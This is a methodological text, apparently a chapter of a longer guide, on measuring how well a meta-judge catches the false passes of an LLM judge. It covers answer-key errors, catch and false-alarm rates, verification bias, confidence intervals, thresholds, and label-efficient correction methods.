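The rubric's author did not plan for these mistakes, but the researchers constructed them deliberately, and all 12 are omissions. The results therefore do not measure how often a rubric catches unforeseen errors in general, but they show that a rubric can catch every planned error and still miss every error of another type.

Asgari and colleagues asked the model that had written a rubric to write the test reports for it too. The rubric failed 94 percent of correct reports, but the test did not reveal this fault. The judge's verdicts matched the model's intended verdicts on 71 or 72 of the 72 test reports, because the model had written its "good" reports to the same mistaken standard. Some of the cases in an audit's test set should therefore come from people who have not seen the audit instructions.

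### Errors in the answer key

A key to planted errors usually omits any other mistakes in the outputs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), researchers planted 150 errors, five in each output. If a reviewing model found a real error that was already in the output, the scoring counted it as a false alarm.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* checked how often this happened in its own data. The study changed one claim in a set of source passages, for example by turning a 48 percent rise in attendance into a 35 percent rise. Three models answered questions from the altered passages, and the same models then judged the answers against the originals. An automatic label recorded only whether an answer had adopted the altered claim, whereas the judges had to flag any factual error. In the main data, the judges flagged 209 of the 1,087 cases labeled as having avoided the claim. Taken at face value, this is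 a false-alarm rate of 19 percent.

A human reviewer then examined 25 flags that the labels had called false alarms:

| Finding | Flags |
|---|---|
| The answer contained another real error | 22 |
| The label was wrong, and the answer had adopted the altered claim | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| Confirmed false alarm | 0 |

In one case, the judge correctly flagged an answer that avoided the altered claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but attributed a lease accounting rule to changes at the commission. The source attributed the rule to a different body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

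Wrong labels also caused some apparent misses. In three of the nine the reviewer examined, the answer had not really adopted the altered claim. The reviewer found no overlooked errors in 31 answers that both the label and the judge had treated as clean. Most of the apparent 19 percent false-alarm rate probably came from errors in the answer key, but the true rate may not be zero, because one person made all these decisions on a sample chosen to cover different kinds of cases.

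Keys based on tests can have the opposite fault and label a correct output as wrong. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of hardware designs and found that six of the "buggy" versions were equivalent to the correct ones and had failed only because of timing and start-up effects in the simulator. These six accounted for 59 of the 118 cases in which a model accepted a supposedly buggy design.

Labelling errors are especially serious for a set of false passes. A good judge rejects most wrong outputs but passes most correct outputs that the key mislabels as wrong, so keeping only the judge's passes concentrates the labelling errors. In Mahmud's data, 5 percent of the "buggy" designs had the wrong label, but they produced half of the apparent false passes. A meta-judge that correctly upheld those passes would seem to miss half of the judge's errors.

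Reference answers written by experts can also contain errors. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages in the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. They therefore built their answer key from the transcripts.

Someone should recheck the key before publishing a catch rate, preferably without knowing what the meta-judge decided. The recheck should include a random sample of cases where the meta-judge and the key agree, since these can reveal errors they share. If it covers only the cases where they disagree, every correction improves the meta-judge's result.

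### Degrading good text by a known amount

Planted errors are usually either present or absent, but *LLM as a Meta-Judge* also varies their severity. It uses a model to damage texts on purpose at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase at level 0 to severe fabrication at level 5.

For an audit, experimenters could run the real judge on these texts and keep the ones it passes. The catch rate at each level would show how serious an error has to be for the meta-judge to detect it. The paraphrases could serve as controls with harmless edits. People would still have to check a sample, because the model may not produce the requested damage.

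The researchers ranked automatic scoring methods by how closely each followed the damage levels, and again by how closely each followed human ratings. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order is identical. The correlation reached about 0.96 for answers to questions in Czech and Slovak. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 for news summaries, depending on the model and prompt that produced the damage, and from 0.28 to 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation. The high values for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation are partly an artifact, because one scoring method discarded Cyrillic letters, which made it easy to identify as bad.

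A high correlation shows that the artificial data can help choose between scoring methods on that task, but the measured catch rates may still be unrealistic. Suppose three meta-judges catch 95, 90 and 85 percent of degraded texts but 50, 40 and 30 percent of natural errors. Both sets rank the meta-judges in the same order, but every catch rate is at least 45 points higher on the degraded texts.

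The researchers also warn against using the same model to generate the damage and to judge it. They say a new task or language may still require a small set of human ratings to show that the method works.

### Checking someone else's test set

- Did the judge under audit pass every case, using its normal settings?
- Do the correct passes come from the same tasks as the false ones, and is there also a random sample of ordinary correct passes?
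- Does the study give separate catch rates for planted and natural errors, and for each type of error?
- Did anyone confirm that the planted errors are real errors and that the editing does not give them away?
- Did people who had not seen the audit instructions contribute some of the cases?
- Did someone recheck the key, including cases where it agreed with the meta-judge?
- Did the developers hold back whole tasks before they adjusted the prompt or threshold?
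- Does the study report the false-alarm rate next to the catch rate?

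## Calculating the catch rate and its uncertainty

With a complete answer key, every pass in an audit falls into one of four groups: caught false passes (C), missed false passes (M), false alarms (A) and correct passes left alone (L). Four rates follow from these counts:

- catch rate = C / (C + M)
- false-alarm rate = A / (A + L)
- precision = C / (C + A)
- share of false passes left after the audit = M / (M + L)

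Suppose a judge passes 6,000 outputs, of which 600 are wrong. A meta-judge with a catch rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent reviews all of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False passes** | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| **Correct passes** | 270 | 5,130 | 5,400 |
| **Total** | 690 | 5,310 | 6,000 |

Precision is 420/690, or 61 percent. Removing every flagged pass leaves 5,310 passes, of which 180 are wrong, so the share of false passes falls from 10 to 3.4 percent.

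Now suppose that only 60 of the 6,000 passes are wrong. The same meta-judge flags 42 false passes and 297 correct ones, so precision falls to 12 percent. A reviewer has to read about eight flags to find one real error, although the meta-judge is no worse than before.

If b is the base rate, r the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + a(1 − b))

share of false passes left = (1 − r)b / ((1 − r)b + (1 − a)(1 − b))

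Precision is below one half when the base rate is below a / (a + r), which is 6.7 percent here. At the 3.6 percent base rate of the judge in *AMA-Bench*, this meta-judge's precision would be about 34 percent. On a test set in which half the passes are false, it would be 93 percent. Precision measured on a test set therefore has to be recalculated for the base rate expected in use.

### Checking the totals first

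A mistake in reading the meta-judge's replies can make all these rates wrong. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how often small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. A judge labeled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run of their pilot produced 190 CORRECT labels, 10 RETRACTED, and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR, which would mean that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had initially answered every trivia question correctly.

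Aamir and Bin Adil knew that these totals were impossible because they had read transcripts with wrong answers in them. The program that read the verdicts searched for CORRECT first, and because INCORRECT contains that string, it recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. They fixed the program by matching whole words and searching for INCORRECT first, and then had to repeat only the grading.

The same mistake can happen in an audit that uses the labels SUPPORTED and UNSUPPORTED, where it would turn every flag into an approval. Before calculating anything, it is worth checking that each label occurs at least once, that the flagged, unflagged and unreadable replies add up to the number of passes, and that a few raw replies match what the program recorded.

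The catch rate calculation needs a rule for unreadable replies. Ayyagari (2026) found in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that about 24 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts were unreadable, and switched to a fixed output format. Suppose a meta-judge reviews 100 false passes, flags 53, lets 23 stand and gives 24 unreadable replies. Dropping the unreadable replies gives a catch rate of 53/76, or 70 percent. But if a pass would stand in practice when the reply is unreadable, the catch rate is 53 percent.

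*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests judges that check whether an answer cites an outdated document. It counts an unreadable reply from the judge as a miss if the answer is wrong and as a false alarm if the answer is correct. This keeps a judge from improving its score by giving unreadable replies, but the number of such replies should still be reported separately.

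### Why checking the flags is not enough

In practice, nobody has the complete table. Suppose people read all 690 flagged passes and confirm that 420 are wrong. They now know the precision, 61 percent, but not the catch rate, because they haven't read the 5,310 passes that the meta-judge didn't flag. Anywhere from none to all of those could be wrong, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 7 to 100 percent.

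Reading a sample of the unflagged passes helps only if the calculation accounts for the fraction read. If people read 300 of the 5,310 unflagged passes and find 10 wrong, they have seen 430 false passes in all, including the 420 that the meta-judge flagged. Dividing 420 by 430 gives a catch rate of 98 percent, which is far too high because people read every flagged pass but only about one in eighteen of the unflagged ones.

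Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors perform the definitive test mostly on patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 patients screened with a scan. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to have detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, so the scan detects only 57 percent.

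### Sampling the unflagged passes

The same scaling gives the catch rate of an audit. In a random sample of 300 unflagged passes, 10 are wrong, or 3.3 percent. Applied to all 5,310 unflagged passes, this gives about 177 missed false passes, so

catch rate ≈ 420 / (420 + 177) = 70 percent

The sample has to be random. If the checkers choose passes that look suspicious, they will find too many errors and the estimated catch rate will be too low. If they skip long or difficult outputs, the estimate will probably be too high.

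Each wrong pass in the sample stands for 17.7 wrong passes in the whole set, so chance has a large effect. One way to calculate a 95 percent range is the Wilson interval. If a share p of a sample of n passes is wrong, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 10 wrong passes out of 300, they are 1.8 and 6.0 percent. The rest of the calculation applies these limits to the whole unflagged set:

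| | Wrong share of unflagged passes | Missed false passes | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower limit for errors** | 1.8% | 97 | 420/517 = 81% |
| **Best estimate** | 3.3% | 177 | 420/597 = 70% |
| **Upper limit for errors** | 6.0% | 320 | 420/740 = 57% |

The catch rate is about 70 percent, with a rough 95 percent range of 57 to 81 percent. Reading 1,200 unflagged passes and finding 40 wrong would narrow the range to about 64 to 76 percent. The false-alarm rate is much more certain. Between 4,990 and 5,213 of the unflagged passes are correct, so the 270 false alarms are 4.9 to 5.1 percent of all correct passes.

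The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when errors are rare. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares it with the Wilson interval for samples of 20. Averaged over all possible error rates, the familiar 95 percent interval contains the true value only 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the Wilson interval.

Webber's subject is document searches in lawsuits, where lawyers need to know what share of the relevant documents a search has found. This is the same problem, with retrieved documents in place of flagged passes. The article also covers the case in which people read only a sample of the flags. If C and M are now estimates, the variance of the catch rate is approximately

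(M² × Var(C) + C² × Var(M)) / (C + M)⁴

The variance of each estimate is N² × p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N), where N is the size of the group (flagged or unflagged), n is the number of passes read from it, and p is the share of those that are wrong.

Suppose people read 100 of the 690 flagged passes and find 61 wrong, which implies that the audit caught about 421 false passes. The standard error of the catch rate is then 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.3 if they read all 690. Reading the other 590 would make the estimate only slightly more precise, so the time would be better spent on unflagged passes.

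This formula again gives a symmetric range, so it is more useful for planning than for the final result. Webber compared nine methods and recommends a simulation. For each group, the simulation draws a plausible number of relevant documents based on that group's sample. It then calculates the share found, and repeats the whole process 40,000 times. The range is the middle 95 percent of the results.

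The calculation also assumes that the checkers are right. If they wrongly mark 1 percent of the correct passes in the sample as wrong, they will report about 13 errors instead of 10, and the estimated catch rate will fall from 70 to 65 percent. A second reader should therefore check the few errors found among the unflagged passes and reread some of the passes that seemed correct.

#### Drawing more from the suspicious passes

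If the meta-judge gives each pass a suspicion score, people can read more of the unflagged passes that came close to being flagged. Suppose they sample 200 of the 1,310 most suspicious unflagged passes and find 20 wrong, and sample 100 of the other 4,000 and find 1 wrong. They have to scale up each group separately:

1,310 × 20/200 + 4,000 × 1/100 = 131 + 40 = 171 missed false passes

This gives a catch rate of 71 percent. Treating the 300 passes as one random sample would give 372 missed false passes and a catch rate of 53 percent. Webber notes that dividing a set into groups makes the estimate more precise when the groups differ in their share of errors. But each wrong pass found in the second group counts as 40 in the estimate, so its sample can't be too small.

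### The same catch rate from a test set

In a test set, the experimenters know which passes are false. If the meta-judge flags 70 of 100 false passes, the catch rate is 70 percent, and the Wilson interval runs from 60 to 78 percent. This interval is narrower than the range from the audit in use, even though people read 990 passes there, because the test set contains 100 false passes and the sample of unflagged passes contained only 10 false ones.

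The narrower range allows for chance in which 100 cases entered the test set, but not for a difference between those cases and the false passes in use, so it is not necessarily better. If the planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, a larger test set will narrow the range, but the estimated catch rate will still be too high. The range of 57 to 81 percent describes the passes that the audit actually reviewed.

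People who run an audit can use both a test set and a random sample of unflagged passes. The test set lets them compare meta-judges and prompts with little effort, and the sample shows whether the catch rate holds in use. If the catch rate is 90 percent on the test set but the sample puts it between 57 and 81 percent, the test cases were probably too easy.

### Thresholds and AUC

Many meta-judges can give a suspicion score instead of a plain yes or no, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more false passes and raises more false alarms. If the scores of false and correct passes follow bell curves of equal width, the meta-judge in the example would perform as follows at four thresholds:

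| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | False passes caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 263 | 54 | 83% |
| 5% | 70% | 420 | 270 | 61% |
| 10% | 81% | 488 | 540 | 47% |
| 20% | 91% | 545 | 1,080 | 34% |

All four rows describe the same meta-judge, so a report that gives only "a 91 percent catch rate" could make it look much better than one that gives only "44 percent".

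The AUC, which is 0.94 here, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is useful for comparing meta-judges before anyone has chosen a threshold, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. But an audit runs at one threshold, and two meta-judges with the same AUC can have different catch rates at that threshold. If people have time to investigate only 1 percent of correct passes, the AUC still includes performance at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, which is irrelevant to them.

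A meta-judge that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but its prompt's wording can have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues built their test from technical standards for the internet. A wrong answer cites a standard that a newer one has replaced. A matching correct answer, called a decoy, cites a standard that a newer one has updated but not replaced. The judges saw summaries of both standards and a record of replacements from which the researchers had deleted half the entries.

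Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 caught 9 of the 24 wrong answers whose entries were missing. When the prompt warned that the record was incomplete, it caught 23. But it also flagged 8 of the 48 decoys, up from none, a drawback that the catch rate doesn't measure.

In the pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every citation of an old standard, even when the question was about a date before the replacement existed. Someone who looked only at its catch rate would have thought it was checking carefully.

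The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a flag. Another 48 correct answers cited a newer standard that had replaced an old one. Given both summaries and no record, Gemini 3.1 Pro called none of these citations outdated, but it raised other complaints about 22 of them. Its false-alarm rate on these answers is therefore 0 or 46 percent, depending on whether other complaints count. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate must use the same definition.

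#### Choosing a threshold

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the threshold that maximizes Youden's J. For an audit, J is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is 0 for random flagging and 1 for a perfect auditor. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate in the example, J is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different AI models show some behavior, such as breaking a safety rule. J suits that purpose because it is the fraction of the true difference between two models' rates that a judge will measure on average. If the true rates differ by 10 percentage points, a judge with a J of 0.65 will measure an average difference of 6.5 points.

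J suits an audit less well because it gives the two rates equal weight even when correct passes far outnumber false ones. In the example, J is highest at a false-alarm rate of about 14 percent, where the meta-judge catches 517 false passes and raises 751 false alarms. If people can read only 700 flags, it is more sensible to choose the lowest threshold that produces no more than 700.

Whatever the rule, the labelled cases used to choose the threshold can't also be used to measure the catch rate. If twenty thresholds are compared on one set of cases, the best will rank first partly by luck. Collot and colleagues therefore call for choosing the threshold on separate labelled data.

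### Why accuracy and agreement can mislead

Overall accuracy is the share of all passes that the meta-judge classifies correctly. When false passes are rare, it can prefer an auditor that does nothing:

| | Accuracy with 600 false passes | Accuracy with 60 false passes | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-judge in the example | 92.5% | 94.8% | 70% |
| Auditor that never flags | 90% | 99% | 0% |

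Agreement with the judge is even less informative, since an auditor that never flags anything agrees with every pass. Cohen's kappa between the flags and the answer key is zero for that auditor, but kappa also changes with the base rate of false passes. For the meta-judge in the example, it falls from 0.61 when there are 600 false passes to 0.20 when there are 60.

Collot and colleagues give a real case in which accuracy favors the judge that misses more. Two judges looked for violations of a rule in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one:

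| | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of correct cases left alone, which equals (J + 1)/2. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge, which is true for their purpose. In an audit, the choice depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Choosing A over B means 16 more violations caught and 64 more false alarms, so A is better only if a missed violation is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. Reporting both rates, rather than a single score, lets readers make this decision for themselves.

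### Several outputs from one task

The intervals so far assume that each false pass is independent evidence. Test sets often contain several outputs from each task, and a meta-judge that misinterprets a task will probably misjudge every output from it. Suppose the 100 false passes in a test set consist of five outputs from each of 20 tasks, and the meta-judge catches every false pass on 14 tasks and none on the other six. The catch rate is 70 percent, but the evidence is closer to 14 successes in 20 attempts than to 70 in 100. Counting tasks instead of outputs widens the 95 percent interval from 60–78 percent to 48–85 percent.

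Real data usually lie somewhere between these two cases. A common solution is to resample by task, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw tasks at random from the test set, as many as it contains, allowing the same task to appear more than once.
2. Keep all the outputs of each task drawn.
3. Calculate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of each rate.

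Zhang did this 10,000 times for the experiment on programs by stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUC on its own programs was 0.617, with a range of 0.555 to 0.679. The whole range is above 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing, but an AUC near the low end would still mean a very weak auditor. Aamir and Bin Adil resampled whole questions for the same reason, since each question appeared in their data with four different objections from the user.

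*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, reports that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated samples of the same item. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent cases.

### When no errors turn up

If the 300 unflagged passes had contained no errors, the estimated catch rate would be 420/420, or 100 percent. Resampling would not reveal any uncertainty, because every new sample drawn from those 300 passes would also contain no errors.

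When a random sample of unflagged passes contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of all unflagged passes that are wrong. If that share is p, a sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so an error-free sample would be unlikely if the share were larger. For a sample of 300, the limit is 1 percent, or 53 missed false passes out of 5,310. An error-free sample of that size therefore supports a catch rate of at least 420/(420 + 53), or about 89 percent, but not 100 percent.

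Small samples make the problem much worse. If people read only 30 unflagged passes, the estimated catch rate is 100 percent if they find no errors, 70 percent if they find one and 54 percent if they find two. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study that reported a 100 percent detection rate for a cervical cancer test after correcting for verification bias. The study had found no missed cases among the patients who had the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered the rate to 70 percent.

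The rule also applies to false-alarm rates and to judges. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, a study of how models combine conflicting changes to a program, a judge accepted none of the bad solutions in a set of 292. The published figures imply that 111 of the 292 were bad, so the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as 2.7 percent.

This limit applies only to the same judge and similar cases. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) also reports a separate blind test that included 20 cases of one type. There, the judge that checks whether a solution is valid on its own accepted two of the four bad solutions.

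### Repeated runs

A meta-judge can give different answers when it reviews the same pass twice. Setting its temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, reduces this variation but may not eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that flipped from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

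Ayyagari had four judges compare answers ten times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark, while the highest rate for any judge on any benchmark was 9.7 percent. The changes were concentrated in close cases and often cancelled out in the totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5 percent of its verdicts but ranked the same models highest in all ten runs.

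The catch rate can stay the same between runs even when the flags change. If a meta-judge catches 70 of 100 false passes in each of two runs, but only 64 of them are caught in both, 12 decisions have changed. A single run is therefore weak grounds for reversing a verdict, which matters to anyone whose work is flagged.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, with uncertainty ranges that account for variation among both runs and test questions. For an audit, this means resampling both runs and tasks. Each run reviews the same errors, so five runs on 100 false passes do not provide 500 independent cases.

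The reported catch rate should also match how the audit will be used. If the audit will run once per verdict, the reported rate should be the average across single runs. Treating a verdict as flagged when any of five runs flags it would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. If the runs' errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per run would rise to about 23 percent.

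### What to compare the meta-judge with

A catch rate of 70 percent is impressive only if simpler methods do worse. The simplest is to flag the same number of passes at random. In the example, the meta-judge flags 690 of 6,000 passes, or 11.5 percent, so random flagging would catch 69 false passes on average, or 11.5 percent of the total. The meta-judge catches about six times as many.

The second comparison uses output length. A script ranks the passes by length and flags the 690 longest, or the 690 shortest if a separate set of cases shows that short outputs are more often wrong. This seems crude but is worth doing, because length beat two of Zhang's three readers on the programs written by stronger models.

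Rerunning the first judge is a tougher comparison. The same judge grades each passed output again with its original prompt, and any fail counts as a flag. Because the judge's verdicts vary between runs, it will catch some of its own false passes. If the meta-judge catches few that the rerun misses, its benefit comes from grading the outputs again rather than from being a better auditor. Both methods should get the same number of model calls, and the report should include how many false passes each one catches that the other misses.

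Some audits also need to be compared with an ordinary program that has the same information. When Shah and colleagues gave their judges a complete record of replacements, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. A program that looks up each standard in the record would catch all 48 without a false alarm. Another test used a record with the entries for 24 wrong answers missing. Gemini caught 23 of those 24 from the summaries alone, but only 1 when it also had the incomplete record. Gemini's near-perfect catch rate with the complete record therefore mostly measured the quality of the record.

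The last comparison gives the same meta-judge the answer key. If the catch rate rises from 70 to 95 percent, the meta-judge missed most of the errors because it lacked knowledge, and better evidence might help. If the rate stays at 70 percent, the cause is more likely to be the prompt, the rubric or the way the meta-judge reads the output. The types of disagreement can also help identify the cause.

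In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a study of memory in language models, six models given the correct evidence reviewed 100 verdicts by another judge. The majority upheld 74 of the 76 verdicts of "correct", "wrong" or "abstain", but changed 19 of the 24 verdicts of "partial". All 19 answers were incomplete but contained nothing wrong or outdated, so the models and the judge disagreed about what "partial" means in the rubric, not about the facts. An auditor without the key could disagree for the same reason, and more evidence would not resolve it.

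Even this result is not an upper limit, because a meta-judge can ignore the key or, like the judge in *OmniStepBench*, mistake it for part of the output.

All these comparisons should use the same passes, because what matters is how often the two methods differ on individual cases. Suppose the meta-judge catches 70 of 100 false passes and a rerun of the judge catches 60. If the meta-judge alone catches 12 and the rerun alone catches 2, equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1 percent of the time. If the numbers are 30 and 20, they would do so about 20 percent of the time. The difference is 10 points in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that the meta-judge is better. (These figures treat the false passes as independent, so when several come from one task, the comparison should also resample by task.)

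## Estimating errors when labels are few or absent

Estimating the catch rate of 57 to 81 percent in the earlier example took 990 human labels, covering all 690 flagged passes and 300 of the unflagged ones. Many teams have only a few dozen labels, or none. Some statistical methods still give estimates, but most replace the missing labels with assumptions about how the judge and the meta-judge err. If an assumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the data.

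### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 82 percent of a system's outputs. The share of correct outputs may be higher or lower, because the judge passes some wrong outputs and fails some correct ones. If θ is the share of outputs that are correct, s the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and e the share of wrong outputs that it passes, the pass rate is

p = sθ + e(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

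θ = (p − e) / (s − e)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. Suppose the judge passes 82 percent of all outputs, including 95 percent of correct ones and 30 percent of wrong ones. Then θ = (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 80 percent. Out of 1,000 outputs, 800 are correct and the judge passes 760 of them. It also passes 60 of the 200 wrong outputs, so 7.3 percent of its 820 passes are false.

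The same equation works for the flags in an audit. If the meta-judge flags a share f of the passes, with catch rate r and false-alarm rate a, the base rate of false passes is

b = (f − a) / (r − a)

In the earlier example, the meta-judge flagged 11.5 percent of the passes, so b = 0.065 / 0.65, or 10 percent. Someone who knows the meta-judge's two rates can estimate the number of false passes this way without reading any more outputs. But the calculation can't be used to test the catch rate, because the catch rate is one of its inputs.

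The estimated base rate is sensitive to small mistakes in the inputs. If planted errors had suggested a catch rate of 90 percent instead of the true 70, the estimate would be 7.6 percent. If the false-alarm rate had come out at 8 percent instead of 5, the estimate would be 5.6 percent, and if that rate had come out above 11.5 percent, the estimate would be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to film recommendations using only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

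*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when r − a is small. If the meta-judge catches 15 percent of false passes and flags 5 percent of correct ones, a one-point change in the flagged share moves the estimated base rate by ten points. If the meta-judge flags nothing, its output doesn't show whether there are no false passes or it is unable to find them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that only independent human data can set a limit on the true rate in that case.

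Even a sensible correction carries over the uncertainty in the error rates it uses. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced a difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but the interval around the corrected figure ran from −14.6 to 19.7.

### Using error rates from another system

People often measure a judge's error rates on one system and apply them to another. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out how far off the corrected result will be. If s and e are the judge's rates on the old system and s′ and e′ its rates on the new one, the error in the estimated θ is

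(θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(e′ − e)) / (s − e)

Suppose the new system is also correct 80 percent of the time, but its wrong outputs look more convincing, so the judge passes 50 percent of them instead of 30 percent. The pass rate is then 86 percent and the corrected estimate is 86.2 percent, which is 6.2 points too high. Collecting more verdicts does not reduce this error.

Such shifts may be large. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of web agents. In that analysis, three judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of successful runs among the shortest third of runs but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest third. In Ameur and colleagues' own partly simulated test with four agents, the correction used exact error rates from the calibration data, but its bias still reached 24.5 percentage points. It never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

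One remedy is to measure error rates separately for different kinds of output, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21 percent of the new system's runs fell into groups that had at least five labels of each kind, compared with 80 percent with 4,800 labels. They recommend labelling a random sample of the new system's own runs instead. In the four-agent test, this kept the bias below 0.3 points.

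### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use such a random sample. The judge grades every output, and people grade a small random sample. The average difference between the two sets of grades on the sample then corrects the judge's overall average:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs + (human pass rate on the sample − judge's pass rate on the sample)

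Suppose the judge passes 82 percent of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. In a random sample of 200 of them, the judge passes 166 and people pass 160. The judge's pass rate is 3 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 79 percent. This method requires a random sample and correct human labels, but no assumption about why the judge errs.

The 200 labels alone would also give an estimate of the share of correct outputs, but a less precise one. If the judge has the error rates from the earlier example, adding its verdicts makes the 200 labels about as informative as 310. But if the judge's verdicts are barely related to the truth, adding them makes the estimate less precise. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the verdicts less weight when they are less useful. In the earlier example, the best weight makes the 200 labels about as informative as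 360.

More verdicts cannot raise this gain indefinitely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for any unbiased method of this kind, labels can become at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as valuable, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² is at most one half. Each label is then worth at most two, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. (The precise condition is that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.) The limit arises because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does, so its verdicts say little about which outputs are wrong.

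A judge that often agrees with the truth does not necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time and a judge passes 95 percent of its outputs at random. The judge agrees with the truth 90.5 percent of the time, but its verdicts save no labels because they are unrelated to whether an output is correct.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible gain on two benchmarks of knowledge and conversation. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the limit is a mathematical result and applies equally to newer ones. The limit is higher where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make each label as useful as up to four.

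In an audit, the limit of two applies when the meta-judge's accuracy is below the share of passes that are correct. When 600 of the 6,000 passes in the earlier example were false, 90 percent of the passes were correct and the meta-judge was 92.5 percent accurate. With its flags, 100 labels estimate the base rate about as precisely as 160 labels would alone. With only 60 false passes, 99 percent of the passes are correct and the meta-judge is 94.8 percent accurate, so the limit applies, and 100 labels with flags are equivalent to only about 109 without them. The meta-judge reduces the number of labels needed the least when errors are rare, which is also when a random sample finds the fewest errors.

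Prediction-powered inference estimates the base rate of false passes. To estimate the catch rate, people also have to check a sample of the meta-judge's flags, estimate from it how many false passes the meta-judge caught, and divide by the estimated total number of false passes.

### Calibrating judges on a few labelled datasets

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, used labels for some models to correct verdicts on others. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models judged all the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. One of these six labelled sets already existed, and producing the other five took about 200 hours.

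Most of the judges approved more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. All 14 judges missed the same 26 percent of the invalid items, so no vote among them could have caught them.

The correction applies the Rogan-Gladen equation to every pair of judge and system. If θᵢ is the share of system i's feedback that is valid, and sⱼ and eⱼ are the shares of valid and invalid feedback that judge j approves, the approval rate should be

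pᵢⱼ = sⱼθᵢ + eⱼ(1 − θᵢ)

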